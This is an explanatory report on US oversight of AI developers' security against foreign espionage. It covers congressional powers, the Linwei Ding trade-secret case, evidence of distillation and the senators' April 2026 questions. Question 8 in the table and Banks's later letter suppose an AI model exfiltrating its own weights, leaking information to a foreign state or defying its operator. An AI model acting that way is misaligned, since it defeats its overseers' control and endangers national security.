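# Government oversight of AI developers on foreign espionage and security measures

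## What are governments trying to protect, and what powers do they have to ask about it?

Companies that build the most capable AI systems have files and know-how that a foreign intelligence service could use. Governments, especially the US government, now ask these companies how they would detect a spy, who can access their most valuable files and whom they would tell after a theft. In April 2026, two US senators put such questions to nine AI companies. In June, a government order restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. In November, Congress began an inquiry into Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that run such models.

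Officials have to ask because most of the secrets are private property. The American classification system, which limits who may handle state secrets, covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026). A company's AI model normally falls outside that system, even if its theft could do great damage.

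Companies also don't usually employ people to do counterintelligence, the work of detecting and defeating foreign intelligence services. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), a federal office, gives two reasons in *Economic Espionage*. The work takes money that could pay for growth, and shareholders push companies into foreign markets where spies can reach them more easily. The NCSC concludes that the private sector cannot stop foreign theft alone. This conclusion is unsurprising from an office with a mandate to help companies, but the point about cost is hard to dispute.

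### What a frontier developer holds

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the limit of what AI can do. Its most obvious asset is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Producing the weights takes thousands of specialised chips and often months of work, but copying them takes very little. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one or two bytes each, fills one or two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Serving it to millions of users would still take many chips, which is one reason governments treat chips as part of the same problem.

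Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training or running models. They may be worth more than the weights in the long run, since a stolen model becomes outdated, while a cheaper training method can also be used for later models. They are also harder to protect, because engineers need to know them to do their jobs and can leave with them in their heads or notes.

Another asset is training data, which can include examples that paid experts wrote and records of users' conversations. Those conversations would interest a spy in their own right, because people paste contracts and source code into them. Some developers, including Google and Amazon, also design their own AI chips. Every developer also holds information about what it will train next, where it will build data centres, and which weaknesses in its own defences it has not yet fixed.

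### Four routes of loss

Hacking means breaking into the company's network from outside, perhaps with a stolen password or through a flaw in a supplier's software. The attacker then works towards privileged access, which is permission to read, copy or change sensitive systems such as those that hold the weights. The last step is exfiltration, moving the data out without authorization. A terabyte leaving the network at once is easy to notice, but an attacker can send it in small pieces over time.

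Insider threat is the risk that someone who already has legitimate access steals, leaks or sabotages a developer's work. A foreign government can coerce such a person by putting pressure on relatives in their home country. If the target is a method rather than a file, there may be no file transfer for a security team to detect.

Distillation lets someone copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into the developer's systems or obtaining the model's weights. The copier opens accounts with the developer, sends the model a very large number of questions, and trains another model on the answers. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. They lose out when a competitor does it without permission, and each individual query looks like one from a paying customer.

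A buyer whom US rules bar from purchasing advanced chips can get them through a front company or a reseller in a third country, or rent time on the same chips in somebody else's data centre. Nothing is taken from the AI developer, but the United States loses part of its lead in computing power. It is debatable whether this counts as espionage, but a thief would need such chips to turn stolen weights into a working service.

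The route determines whom it makes sense to question. Asking a developer which people have privileged access helps assess the risks from hacking and insiders. It reveals little about distillation, because that evidence is in customer records, and almost nothing about chips, because sellers, shippers and cloud providers hold that evidence.

### From a letter to a law

Any member of Congress can write a letter to a company. Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks did so in April, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Banks Press American AI Companies on Chinese Espionage Safeguards*. Companies have no legal duty to reply. The power to compel a response belongs to the House and the Senate as bodies, which have delegated it to their committees. According to the Congressional Research Service, a member generally cannot use it without a committee's support. Grassley chairs the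 Judiciary Committee, but even a chair's letter is only a request until a subpoena follows.

Lying in reply is riskier than not replying. Federal law punishes wilfully false statements in a committee's investigation with up to five years in prison, even if they were not made under oath. It is doubtful that this law covers replies to a senator who writes without a committee's authority, since it refers to investigations under that authority.

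A briefing is also voluntary, and a single senator can ask for one. Company staff or agency officials explain something to members or their aides, usually in private. The Congressional Research Service describes such informal contacts as the "unseen but predominant" part of congressional investigations. Private briefings suit this subject because anything a company says publicly about its defences also reaches the people it wants to keep out.

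A hearing needs a committee, although in the Senate one member present can be enough to take testimony. Witnesses often testify under oath. They may refuse to incriminate themselves, but they have no right to introduce their own evidence or cross-examine anyone. Some committees can also take depositions, which are private, sworn interviews that staff can conduct. Nearly every House standing committee currently has this power. Fewer Senate committees do. The Congressional Research Service's list of those that appear to have it includes Foreign Relations and Commerce but not Judiciary or Banking.

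Any member of Congress can send a company a document-preservation request, telling it to keep records that Congress may want later. Members of the minority party often do so because they cannot issue subpoenas but may win the majority at the next election. The law firm Covington describes the practice in Inside Political Law's *The Paper Trail Starts Now* (2026). In February 2026, for example, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House's select committee on China, told the company World Liberty Financial to keep its records of dealings with the administration and foreign investors.

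The request itself has no more legal force than any other letter. But a duty to preserve records usually begins once an investigation is reasonably foreseeable, and a company that has received such a letter will find it hard to argue that it didn't foresee one. According to Co-Equal, a non-profit that advises on congressional oversight, destroying records to impede a congressional investigation can carry up to five years in prison, or up to 20 if the investigation falls under a federal agency.

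A company is legally required to answer Congress only if it is subpoenaed. The Supreme Court explained the need for subpoenas in 1927, observing that "mere requests for such information often are unavailing". Most House committees let the chair issue subpoenas alone. In the Senate, only the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its investigations subcommittee do. Chairs of other Senate committees need the consent of the senior minority member or, typically, a committee vote, so Grassley could not subpoena an AI company alone.

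The company has few ways to resist the subpoena. It generally cannot go to court to block it in advance, so to contest it the company must refuse to comply and defend the refusal later. A corporation has no privilege against self-incrimination. Objecting that the demand is too broad may not help much, since in 1960 the Supreme Court upheld a subpoena for "all records, correspondence, and memoranda" of an organisation on a given subject.

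If the company still refuses, its officers risk contempt of Congress, a misdemeanour that carries a fine and up to a year in prison. The full House or Senate customarily votes on the citation before the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, so the threat could be weak against a company that the administration wants to protect. A conviction may not produce the documents, but Congress can also sue for them. A statute clearly allows the Senate to sue in the federal court in Washington, and in the last Congress the Senate approved such a suit against the chief executive of Steward Health Care, a hospital company. The House has no equivalent statute, and the Congressional Research Service expects more litigation over its authority to sue. Either chamber could in theory have a witness arrested, though neither seems to have done so since the 1930s.

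Legislation is the strongest tool but also the slowest, because both chambers must pass the same text and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. A law can give companies a standing duty to report information that they could otherwise decline to provide. It can also change the agencies that request the information. For instance, a bill from the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) has a section on the National Security Agency's authority to "correlate, evaluate, and disseminate certain intelligence".

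A senator acting alone can write letters, ask for a briefing, request that records be preserved, and introduce a bill. They can also delay Senate business, including votes on nominees, but this pressures agencies far more than companies.

### Who does the asking

A committee may compel answers only on subjects its chamber has assigned to it. In 1953 the Supreme Court threw out a contempt conviction because a committee with authority over lobbying had demanded records about attempts to sway public opinion. No single committee has AI espionage as its subject, so several work on it.

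| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary Committee | Handles espionage and immigration law; oversees the FBI |
| Senate Banking Committee | Handles export-control law in the Senate; oversees BIS |
| Senate Select Committee on Intelligence | Oversees the intelligence agencies, largely behind closed doors |
| House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence | Does the same work in the House |
| House Foreign Affairs Committee | Handles export-control law in the House |
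| House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party | Investigates competition with China and recommends policy; cannot send bills to the floor |
| Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | Investigates espionage and theft of trade secrets inside the United States |
| National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) | Coordinates counterintelligence across the government and warns companies about foreign spies |
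| National Security Agency (NSA) | Intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Writes and enforces most export controls, within the Commerce Department |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Tests AI models for the Commerce Department under voluntary agreements |

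The FBI can also compel answers, but it generally does so with prosecutors, grand juries and courts, which requires a suspected crime or a national-security case. NCSC relies on persuasion. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes its bulletins for companies and universities. One from April 2026 was about protecting data and technology from "non-traditional collectors", people who gather information for a foreign state without being professional spies.

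NCSC's future has been in doubt. Defense One's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* (2025) described plans to cut it back. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, as the intelligence committee reported it, would set up a National Counterintelligence Center. In September 2026, NCSC still had the same name, and its stated mission still included work with the private sector.

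The Commerce Department's testing centre has changed names twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, the standards institute that houses it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its latest name includes "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. A March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026) listed protecting American AI from adversaries among the centre's focus areas. The current description, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, covers guidelines for securing AI systems and assessments of foreign models but does not mention stolen weights.

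The centre is small for its job. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had no permanent leader, and two former officials said the administration had asked its staff to report informally to the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had reported a plan to move three senior officials to the White House. The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but NIST now lists a draft from the centre, open for comment until February 2027.

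### Export controls in outline

To enforce export controls, BIS can inspect exporters' records and issue its own subpoenas, so a chip seller that could ignore a senator's letter may have to give BIS the same information. These controls require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to certain countries, users or uses. An exporter first checks whether the item is on the Commerce Control List, which describes products by technical properties such as a chip's performance, and whether the destination requires a licence. The exporter must also consider who will end up with the item and how they will use it. Sales to organisations on BIS's Entity List need a licence even for many items that others can buy freely. BIS reviews licence applications with other departments and may approve them, attach conditions or refuse. Many items remain controlled after the first sale,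 so a chip exported legally to one country may need a new licence before it goes to another. Some releases of technology to a foreign person inside the United States also count as exports, known as deemed exports.

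## How strong is the evidence that foreign intelligence services target AI developers?

People have stolen secrets from AI companies, and there is strong evidence that Chinese companies have distilled American models. It is much harder to establish how often an intelligence service is behind such losses. A good service leaves few traces, and companies and agencies that find them have reasons to keep quiet. The public evidence is therefore mostly indirect. The best evidence comes from a criminal case, because the defence could challenge it in court.

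### The Linwei Ding case

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains AI models. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied confidential files from May 21, 2022, until May 2, 2023. He copied material from Google's documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors said this helped him evade immediate detection, presumably because the PDFs no longer looked like Google's source files.

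The files described the hardware and software behind Google's AI supercomputers. They covered the design of its Tensor Processing Units (the AI chips it makes for itself), the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a custom networking card. The charges did not involve model weights.

Accounts differ on how much material the former Google engineer took. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The Department of Justice's verdict announcement, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, mentions more than 2,000 pages. The smaller figure may cover only the documents that prosecutors called trade secrets, which numbered 105 according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese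 Firm* (2026).

While he was copying files, Ding was also involved with two companies in China, and he told Google about neither. In June 2022, the head of Rongshu, a young AI company, offered him the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. Ding spent nearly five months in China that winter and joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan, which planned to build software for managing large groups of AI chips. In November he circulated a Zhisuan document that mentioned Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

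Google missed a year of uploads even though it had many of the defences a security auditor would ask for. It logged file transfers, limited network access for staff travelling to China, and compared badge swipes with login locations to catch anyone who seemed to be in two places at once.

On December 2, 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator on December 8 that he had wanted evidence of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but he didn't mention the earlier files. By the Justice Department's account, he downloaded those earlier files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on December 26, and therefore after he signed the statement.

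Google uncovered the rest because Ding had pitched Zhisuan to investors at a public event in Beijing. It learned of the pitch on December 29, a month later, then suspended his access, searched his network history and found the original uploads, the first of which was 19 months old. Camera footage showed another employee swiping Ding's badge at his US office on three days when he was in China. Those swipes should have triggered an alert if his account was also active from a Chinese address on those days. The FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before he was booked to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

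Once Google suspected Ding, it could reconstruct the theft from its logs, but the logs weren't what led Google to suspect him. A trained agent probably wouldn't have pitched a rival company in public the way Ding did.

#### The verdict and the acquittal

On January 29, 2026, after an 11-day trial, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls.

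Ding's lawyers argued that Google had protected the documents too poorly for them to qualify as trade secrets. They said more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the files he copied. According to the indictment, Google restricted the trade secrets to staff whose work required them. Both could be true, since prosecutors treated only a fraction of the copied documents as trade secrets. His lawyers also said he had never used, transferred or tried to sell any of them.

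The espionage convictions lasted less than seven months. According to Courthouse News, Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled before the trial that the law does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft. Prosecutors therefore had to prove only that Ding meant or knew his theft would benefit the Chinese state, not that he worked for a spy agency, and they failed to do so.

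The prosecutors' difficulty was that Ding copied the files between May 2022 and spring 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from the autumn and winter of 2023. In his application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, for example, he promised to help China match international computing power. Prosecutors argued that his download in December 2023 was part of the same crime as the earlier uploads. Chhabria replied that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft.

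On August 20, 2026, a US judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. The judge wrote that there was no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, and that the evidence suggested only that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), which quoted the ruling.

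The theft convictions stood. In an earlier order, Chhabria had found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his company, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison, but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports that on September 1 the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

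In October, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the Beijing start-up investor MiraclePlus, and three partnerships connected to MiraclePlus. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), the legal basis was a 2023 law aimed at foreigners who commit or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. That description doesn't mention a foreign government, so the sanctions don't contradict the acquittal.

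The FBI had described Ding's conviction as the first on AI-related economic espionage charges, but the judge has since set aside that verdict and acquitted him on those charges. The case therefore no longer supports a claim of state espionage, but it is evidence of commercial theft by an insider. The acquittal doesn't show that Chinese intelligence has no interest in Google.

Prosecutions are also a poor guide to how much espionage there is. They depend on someone noticing the theft and reporting it, and on the suspect being within reach of an American court. An intelligence officer who hacks a developer from Beijing may never face trial.

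### Gladstone AI's claim

Gladstone AI, an American company that advises the government on AI risks, made a much stronger claim in April 2025. Its report *America's Superintelligence Project* concluded that foreign spies had almost certainly already penetrated the frontier AI labs. The report drew on interviews with people who had worked in AI labs, intelligence and special operations, most of them unnamed.

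Former employees can describe careless security well, and they have good reasons to stay anonymous. But weak defences show only that a spy could get in. Concluding that one has got in also requires assuming that a capable service tried and that nobody stopped it. This is a reasonable but unproven assumption about China's intelligence services and some of the world's most valuable companies.

Outsiders can do little to check the claim because they can't question unnamed sources or inspect the companies' incident records. An interviewee who knew of a particular intrusion might also be legally barred from describing it. The claim is hard to disprove too, because a lab that has found no spies may have missed them. "Almost certainly" is therefore best read as the judgement of some well-connected people. A congressional committee could test the claim better than the public by asking companies in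 private what intrusions they have found and how they looked for them.

### What past espionage has cost companies

In *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, Kao and Tadepalli (2025) identified 164 publicly disclosed attempts to steal proprietary information from US firms, using court records, government announcements, news reports and the work of cybersecurity companies. In 126 of these, the information reached its intended recipient. They attributed 129 of the 164 attempts to China. The semiconductor industry was the most frequent target.

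They then ran an event study, which tracks companies before and after an event and compares them with companies that did not experience it. Their model accounts for fixed differences between companies and for year-to-year changes in each industry. It estimates how far targeted companies departed from the path this predicts, from four years before the theft began to ten years after. Before the theft, targeted companies were developing much like others in their industry. Within five years of the start of a successful theft, their revenue and their spending on research and development (R&D) were roughly 40% lower than expected from the comparison, and the effect lasted for up to a decade.

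Kao and Tadepalli used the 38 failed attempts to test whether spies tend to pick companies that are about to decline anyway. In one attempt, a technical director at the paint company Valspar downloaded trade secrets to take to a competitor but was arrested before he could deliver them. The companies targeted in failed attempts showed no decline, which suggests that the theft itself causes the harm.

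The difference between successful and failed theft attempts is statistically significant for revenue, but the R&D figures are too noisy to tell the two groups apart. The test also assumes that the groups would otherwise have fared alike, but companies that catch a thief in time may be better run.

A bigger problem is that the researchers could count only thefts that were detected and disclosed, which they acknowledge may be very different from typical thefts. Undisclosed thefts would add to the total damage, but the average theft may well do less harm than the ones counted. All the revenue losses came from cases in which the victim claimed above-median damages, and companies have less reason to report thefts that cost them little.

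The 40% figure also doesn't apply to AI developers, because the revenue losses were greatest in industries that spend relatively little on R&D, where a stolen technology stays valuable for longer. Frontier AI spends heavily on R&D, and a stolen training method might be out of date within a year. But governments worry most about what a rival state could do with a stolen model, which revenue losses don't measure.

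The study's results for whole industries are harder to believe. US exports in targeted sectors fell by 60% over ten years, which Kao and Tadepalli call surprisingly large. Chinese exports in the same sectors showed no net gain after successful thefts but rose after failed ones, so it is unclear who gained from the thefts, if anyone.

Kao and Tadepalli expected victims to become more secretive, but found no sign that they did. Companies kept patenting with inventors in China at about the same rate. The number of Asian scientists they employed fell by 50% within five years, compared with 30% for other scientists, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers attribute this difference to Asian scientists having better offers elsewhere, because employees' reviews of workplace inclusiveness did not get worse. These reviews are weak evidence against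 discrimination, since they may not show whom a company declined to hire.

The study provides little evidence about intelligence services specifically. It includes any theft of proprietary information for a foreign beneficiary, and many of the thieves planned to start their own company or help a small one, much as Ding did. Other cases involved foreign universities or government agencies, including China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service. In most cases, Kao and Tadepalli could not identify a company that benefited, so their data can't show how often a government directed the theft.

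### Distillation and the April 2026 hearing

In early 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reported that Chinese companies had been distilling their models. Anthropic, which gave the most detail, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions with its models, according to Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. That averages fewer than 700 interactions per account, so many accounts may not have stood out individually.

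The White House accused China of industrial-scale distillation and promised to share intelligence with the three developers, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. China denies the accusation.

The companies are well placed to detect distillation because their records show which accounts behave alike. But they gain commercially if the government restricts their Chinese competitors, and outsiders can't examine the full records. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, nevertheless considers the evidence strong.

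At a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on Chinese theft of American innovation on April 22, 2026, Toner testified that distillation helps Chinese developers but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up with American ones. She called Chinese scientists and engineers "genuinely innovative" and said a policy that assumes their progress comes only from theft would be mistaken.

Part of Toner's argument is that distillation, which developers now use largely to produce training data, can shorten or replace some stages of development, but the copier still needs chips, engineers and a training process of its own. Someone who steals the weights gets the finished model and can modify it freely, so Toner ranks weights as the highest priority for protection. Algorithmic secrets may be easier to take, since a valuable one can be a single sentence in an internal message.

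She also warned that a narrow campaign against distillation could backfire, because stricter monitoring would block some legitimate customers and could divert staff from more serious problems, such as Chinese use of American models for cyberattacks. She preferred measures that help against several threats at once. For example, she asked the Justice Department to clarify that developers can cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law, because company lawyers were limiting what developers shared. She also wanted Congress to consider removing legal barriers to closer vetting and monitoring of staff, but opposed broad measures against immigrants, whose work American AI companies depend on.

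Toner's case for balance is persuasive, but it rests partly on uncertainty about how much distillation helps, which she said public information does not settle. If distillation turned out to supply most of a Chinese model's abilities, blocking it would deserve a higher priority than she gave it.

None of this shows that an intelligence service is involved. The reports Toner described concern Chinese companies, which the American developers accused of breaking their terms of service. Toner listed as an open question whether the Chinese companies were coordinating their efforts, "with or without assistance from the government", and asked the FBI and the intelligence agencies to find out. The White House may have unpublished evidence, but evidence that several Chinese companies broke a contract isn't enough to support an accusation against China.

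### Has a state stolen a frontier model's weights?

No government or developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a foreign intelligence service has stolen an AI model's weights. Helen Toner's testimony gave three examples of trade secrets stolen from leading AI companies, and none involved weights. In 2023, an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how it develops its technology. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, took designs for the company's chips and supercomputers. In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading US developers. Toner did not attribute the OpenAI or Mercor breach to a government.

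The Mercor theft shows that attackers can remove data on the scale of a leading model's weights, which Toner estimated at several terabytes. But a frontier developer may guard its weights more closely than a supplier guards its data, so the theft doesn't show that attackers could do the same there. The suspected intelligence operation at Nvidia, which Congress began investigating in November 2026, is also weak evidence of this, because Nvidia's main business is chips.

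The lack of a confirmed case is only modestly reassuring. A spy who copied the weights would leave the originals in place, and a government could run the copy in its own data centres without offering it to the public. If the developer's monitoring missed the transfer, as Google's missed Ding's uploads, there might be no other sign of the theft.

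## What did two senators ask nine AI companies in April 2026?

On April 29, 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley of Iowa and Jim Banks of Indiana, both Republicans, asked nine American AI companies how they protect their models from Chinese spies. They wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. The letters were identical apart from the company's name. Their text appears in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026).

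The recipients range from Amazon, which employs more than a million people, to two start-ups led by former OpenAI executives. The senators did not write to the developers' suppliers, such as Nvidia and the training-data company Mercor, which hackers had breached that month.

### The senators' reasons

Grassley and Banks began with the conviction of former Google engineer Linwei Ding, whom they did not name. They wrote that the Department of Justice "found" that Chinese national policies had motivated him. That was the prosecution's argument, not a finding, and in August a judge acquitted Ding of economic espionage. His theft convictions still support the narrower point that an insider can steal a developer's secrets. The senators also cited the indictment's account of Chinese state programmes that offer salaries, research funds and lab space to researchers abroad who bring their knowledge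 to China.

The senators' other main source was Gladstone AI's April 2025 report, from which they took the claim that China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter of national policy. They added that the Chinese Communist Party pressures Chinese citizens and ethnic Chinese people abroad who work on frontier AI, and that having relatives or money in mainland China makes someone easier to pressure. They left out Gladstone's boldest claim, that spies had almost certainly already penetrated the labs, and argued only that the companies are vulnerable.

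The senators then wrote that AI is a special case because stealing a model's weights is more like taking "a finished AI product" than a blueprint. The comparison is fair up to a point, since a thief with the weights can skip the training.

But a model's weights may become outdated faster than algorithmic secrets about how to build models. The emphasis on weights therefore makes more sense if the worry is what China could do with a stolen model this year than if it is who will be ahead in five years.

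The letter does not mention distillation, even though US officials were by then accusing China of "industrial-scale" efforts to extract American AI capabilities. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*, which broke the news of the letters, noted that lawmakers were focusing on insider access, not just hacking.

### The nine questions

Five of the nine questions (1, 2, 4, 5 and 6) are about people who already work for the companies.

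| What the senators asked | Risk it addresses | What a useful answer would contain | What a company could say without revealing anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. How do you vet staff, detect insider threats and monitor people with privileged access? | A company hires a spy, or an employee turns against it later | The checks before and after hiring, how often they happen and what they have caught | That it follows industry best practice |
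| 2. Which insider-threat weaknesses do frontier AI companies share, and which remedies matter most? | One kind of gap exposes several companies | Specific gaps, with remedies in order of importance | That insider threat is a challenge in every industry |
| 3. Can you robustly secure weights and other sensitive insights against PRC attackers? If not, what would it take? | A capable state steals a model | A yes or no for a stated class of attacker, the test results behind it, and the missing measures | That it invests heavily in security and keeps improving |
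| 4. How many people have privileged access, whether direct or indirect, to weights or "weight-adjacent assets", and is the number rising or falling? | Every extra person is someone else to recruit, coerce or hack | Yearly counts for each type of access, with definitions | That it gives access only to those who need it |
| 5. How many PRC nationals do you employ, how many have such access, and how has that number changed? | The Chinese government puts pressure on its own citizens | The count of those with access, and what help they get if someone threatens their family | That it complies with employment and export law |
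| 6. Which roles, if any, do you close to PRC nationals? Which are the most sensitive, and how do you screen and monitor the people in them? | A planted or coerced employee reaches the most valuable files | The roles, the legal basis for any exclusion, and the extra checks | That it matches its checks to the sensitivity of the role |
| 7. What is your policy on telling the US government if you detect or suspect that a foreign-linked actor took weights or other sensitive information? If you have none, why not? | The government learns too late to investigate or to warn others | Which agency, how soon, on how much suspicion, and who decides | That it works closely with the authorities |
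| 8. What is your policy if one of your own models tries to exfiltrate weights, passes sensitive information to the PRC or otherwise defies its operator in a way that threatens national security? | The model itself does what an insider would do | The same details, and whether they cover unreleased models and failed attempts | That it tests its models thoroughly |
| 9. What help from Congress or the government would be useful? | Companies lack the government's intelligence and legal powers | Particular laws to change, or particular information the company wants | That it welcomes partnership |

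Question 3 is the bluntest, because it asks whether the companies can keep attackers out at all. Answering "no" would alarm investors and encourage attackers, but a "yes" means little unless the company says which attackers it can stop. The senators did not define "robustly". They could have used the scale from RAND, an American research institute, which runs from SL1 to SL5 according to how capable an attacker a developer can stop. An auditor could test a claim such as "We meet SL3 but not SL4".

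Question 4 has a similar problem. The senators did not define direct access, indirect access or "weight-adjacent assets," so two companies with the same exposure could honestly give very different numbers. An engineer who can open the weights file has direct access. An administrator who can grant herself permission might have indirect access, as might a programmer who can change the code on the servers where the model runs. "Weight-adjacent assets" might include partly trained versions of a model or the keys that decrypt it.

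The first part of question 5 would produce a number of little use, since Amazon's total would include warehouse workers who don't work with AI models. The part about access is more informative, but it doesn't quite match the risk the senators described. They worried about people with family or money in mainland China, many of whom are American citizens and would be missed by a count of PRC nationals. Such a count also raises problems of discrimination.

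Question 2 was clever because it asked about weaknesses common to the industry, which let each company describe its own without admitting to them. Question 9 might also have produced useful answers. A week earlier, Helen Toner had suggested clearer antitrust rules and fewer legal barriers to vetting staff, and the companies could have said whether they agreed without putting their defences at risk.

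Question 8 is relevant to a letter about Chinese espionage because developers now let their models work as agents on internal systems, where an agent may hold passwords and permissions much as an employee does. An agent could copy files because a spy has tricked it or because copying them helps it finish a task, and the result is much the same for a security team. However, the company judges whether an incident "threatened U.S. national security", so one that doesn't want to disclose an incident can interpret that phrase narrowly.

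The senators never asked whether anything had been stolen, which is the biggest gap in their questions. They asked what a company would do after a theft (question 7) and what it believes about its defences today (question 3). A company that had a set of weights stolen in 2025 and has since tightened its security could answer all nine questions truthfully without mentioning the theft.

### The deadline and the replies

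According to the text on Banks's website, the senators asked for written responses by May 26, while Axios reported a deadline of May 20. The May 26 date is more reliable because the website reproduces the letter's wording, though Axios may have seen a different version.

None of the nine companies appears to have published a reply, and neither senator appears to have released or summarised one. The Senate Judiciary Committee posted the nine letters without any answers. Some or all of the companies may well have replied privately. Axios reported at the time that leading AI firms were already giving Congress classified briefings, which would be a more natural place to discuss who can access model weights.

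In mid-May, before either deadline for replies to the senators' voluntary request, Banks wrote to five senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (2026), he asked which incidents companies should have to report immediately. His examples, which were close to questions 7 and 8, were China stealing the weights of an advanced system and a system trying to exfiltrate its own weights. He also asked what the government could do if a company kept national-security information to itself "for financial or political reasons". These questions suggest that he already doubted companies would disclose such information voluntarily.

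In August, Banks wrote to Bessent again about models that companies use internally but have not released. He asked how well companies protect these models from theft and how difficult it would be for China to steal the weights of the most powerful ones (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). This was roughly the same as question 3, but he was asking the government instead of the companies. He may have wanted an official estimate to compare with the companies' own, though he would have had less need to ask if all nine had given him convincing answers.

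He also raised the idea of a "FINRA for AI", modeled on the industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers. Unlike a senator sending questions, such a body could have inspectors.

### Earlier letters about leaks and theft

Senators had been writing to AI companies about security for three years, but at first they worried more about misuse of the models than about theft. In April 2023 Mark Warner, the Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to companies including Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He raised data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model's training data, and adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail. Akin Gump's *Senate Intelligence Committee Chair Calls on AI Companies to Prioritize Security* (2023) reports that he also asked how the companies limited outsiders' access to their models and watched for forbidden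 uses. Warner also pointed to people who had used widely available models to write malware and phishing messages.

The loss of a model's weights became an issue that June, when Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta about its LLaMA model. Meta had given the weights to approved researchers, and soon anyone, including a foreign intelligence service, could download them from file-sharing sites without breaking into Meta's systems. The senators asked how Meta had assessed the risk of a leak before it shared the weights. RAND later counted at least one irreversible leak of a model that ranked among the best of its day, and arguably a second. A developer cannot recall a model's weights once thousands of computers have copies.

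In July 2024 five senators led by Brian Schatz sent OpenAI a letter that was mostly about whether the company would keep its public safety commitments. It also asked how OpenAI would stop foreign adversaries from stealing its models, research or intellectual property. OpenAI answered within days. According to a Washington Post article in the Press Herald, it told the senators that it had consulted more than 100 outside experts on the risks of its GPT-4 Omni model. This reply was about safety testing and would not help anyone judge how hard the model was to steal.

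Grassley wrote separately to OpenAI that week to ask whether its employment agreements stopped staff from taking concerns to federal regulators. His office said it had already asked for the agreements and not received them. OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with the government and that it had dropped its non-disparagement terms.

In April 2026, the senators expanded Schatz's single question into nine and sent them to most of the leading American developers. Their questions were also far more specific than those in the earlier rounds, when nobody had asked for a headcount.

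### The Hugging Face letters

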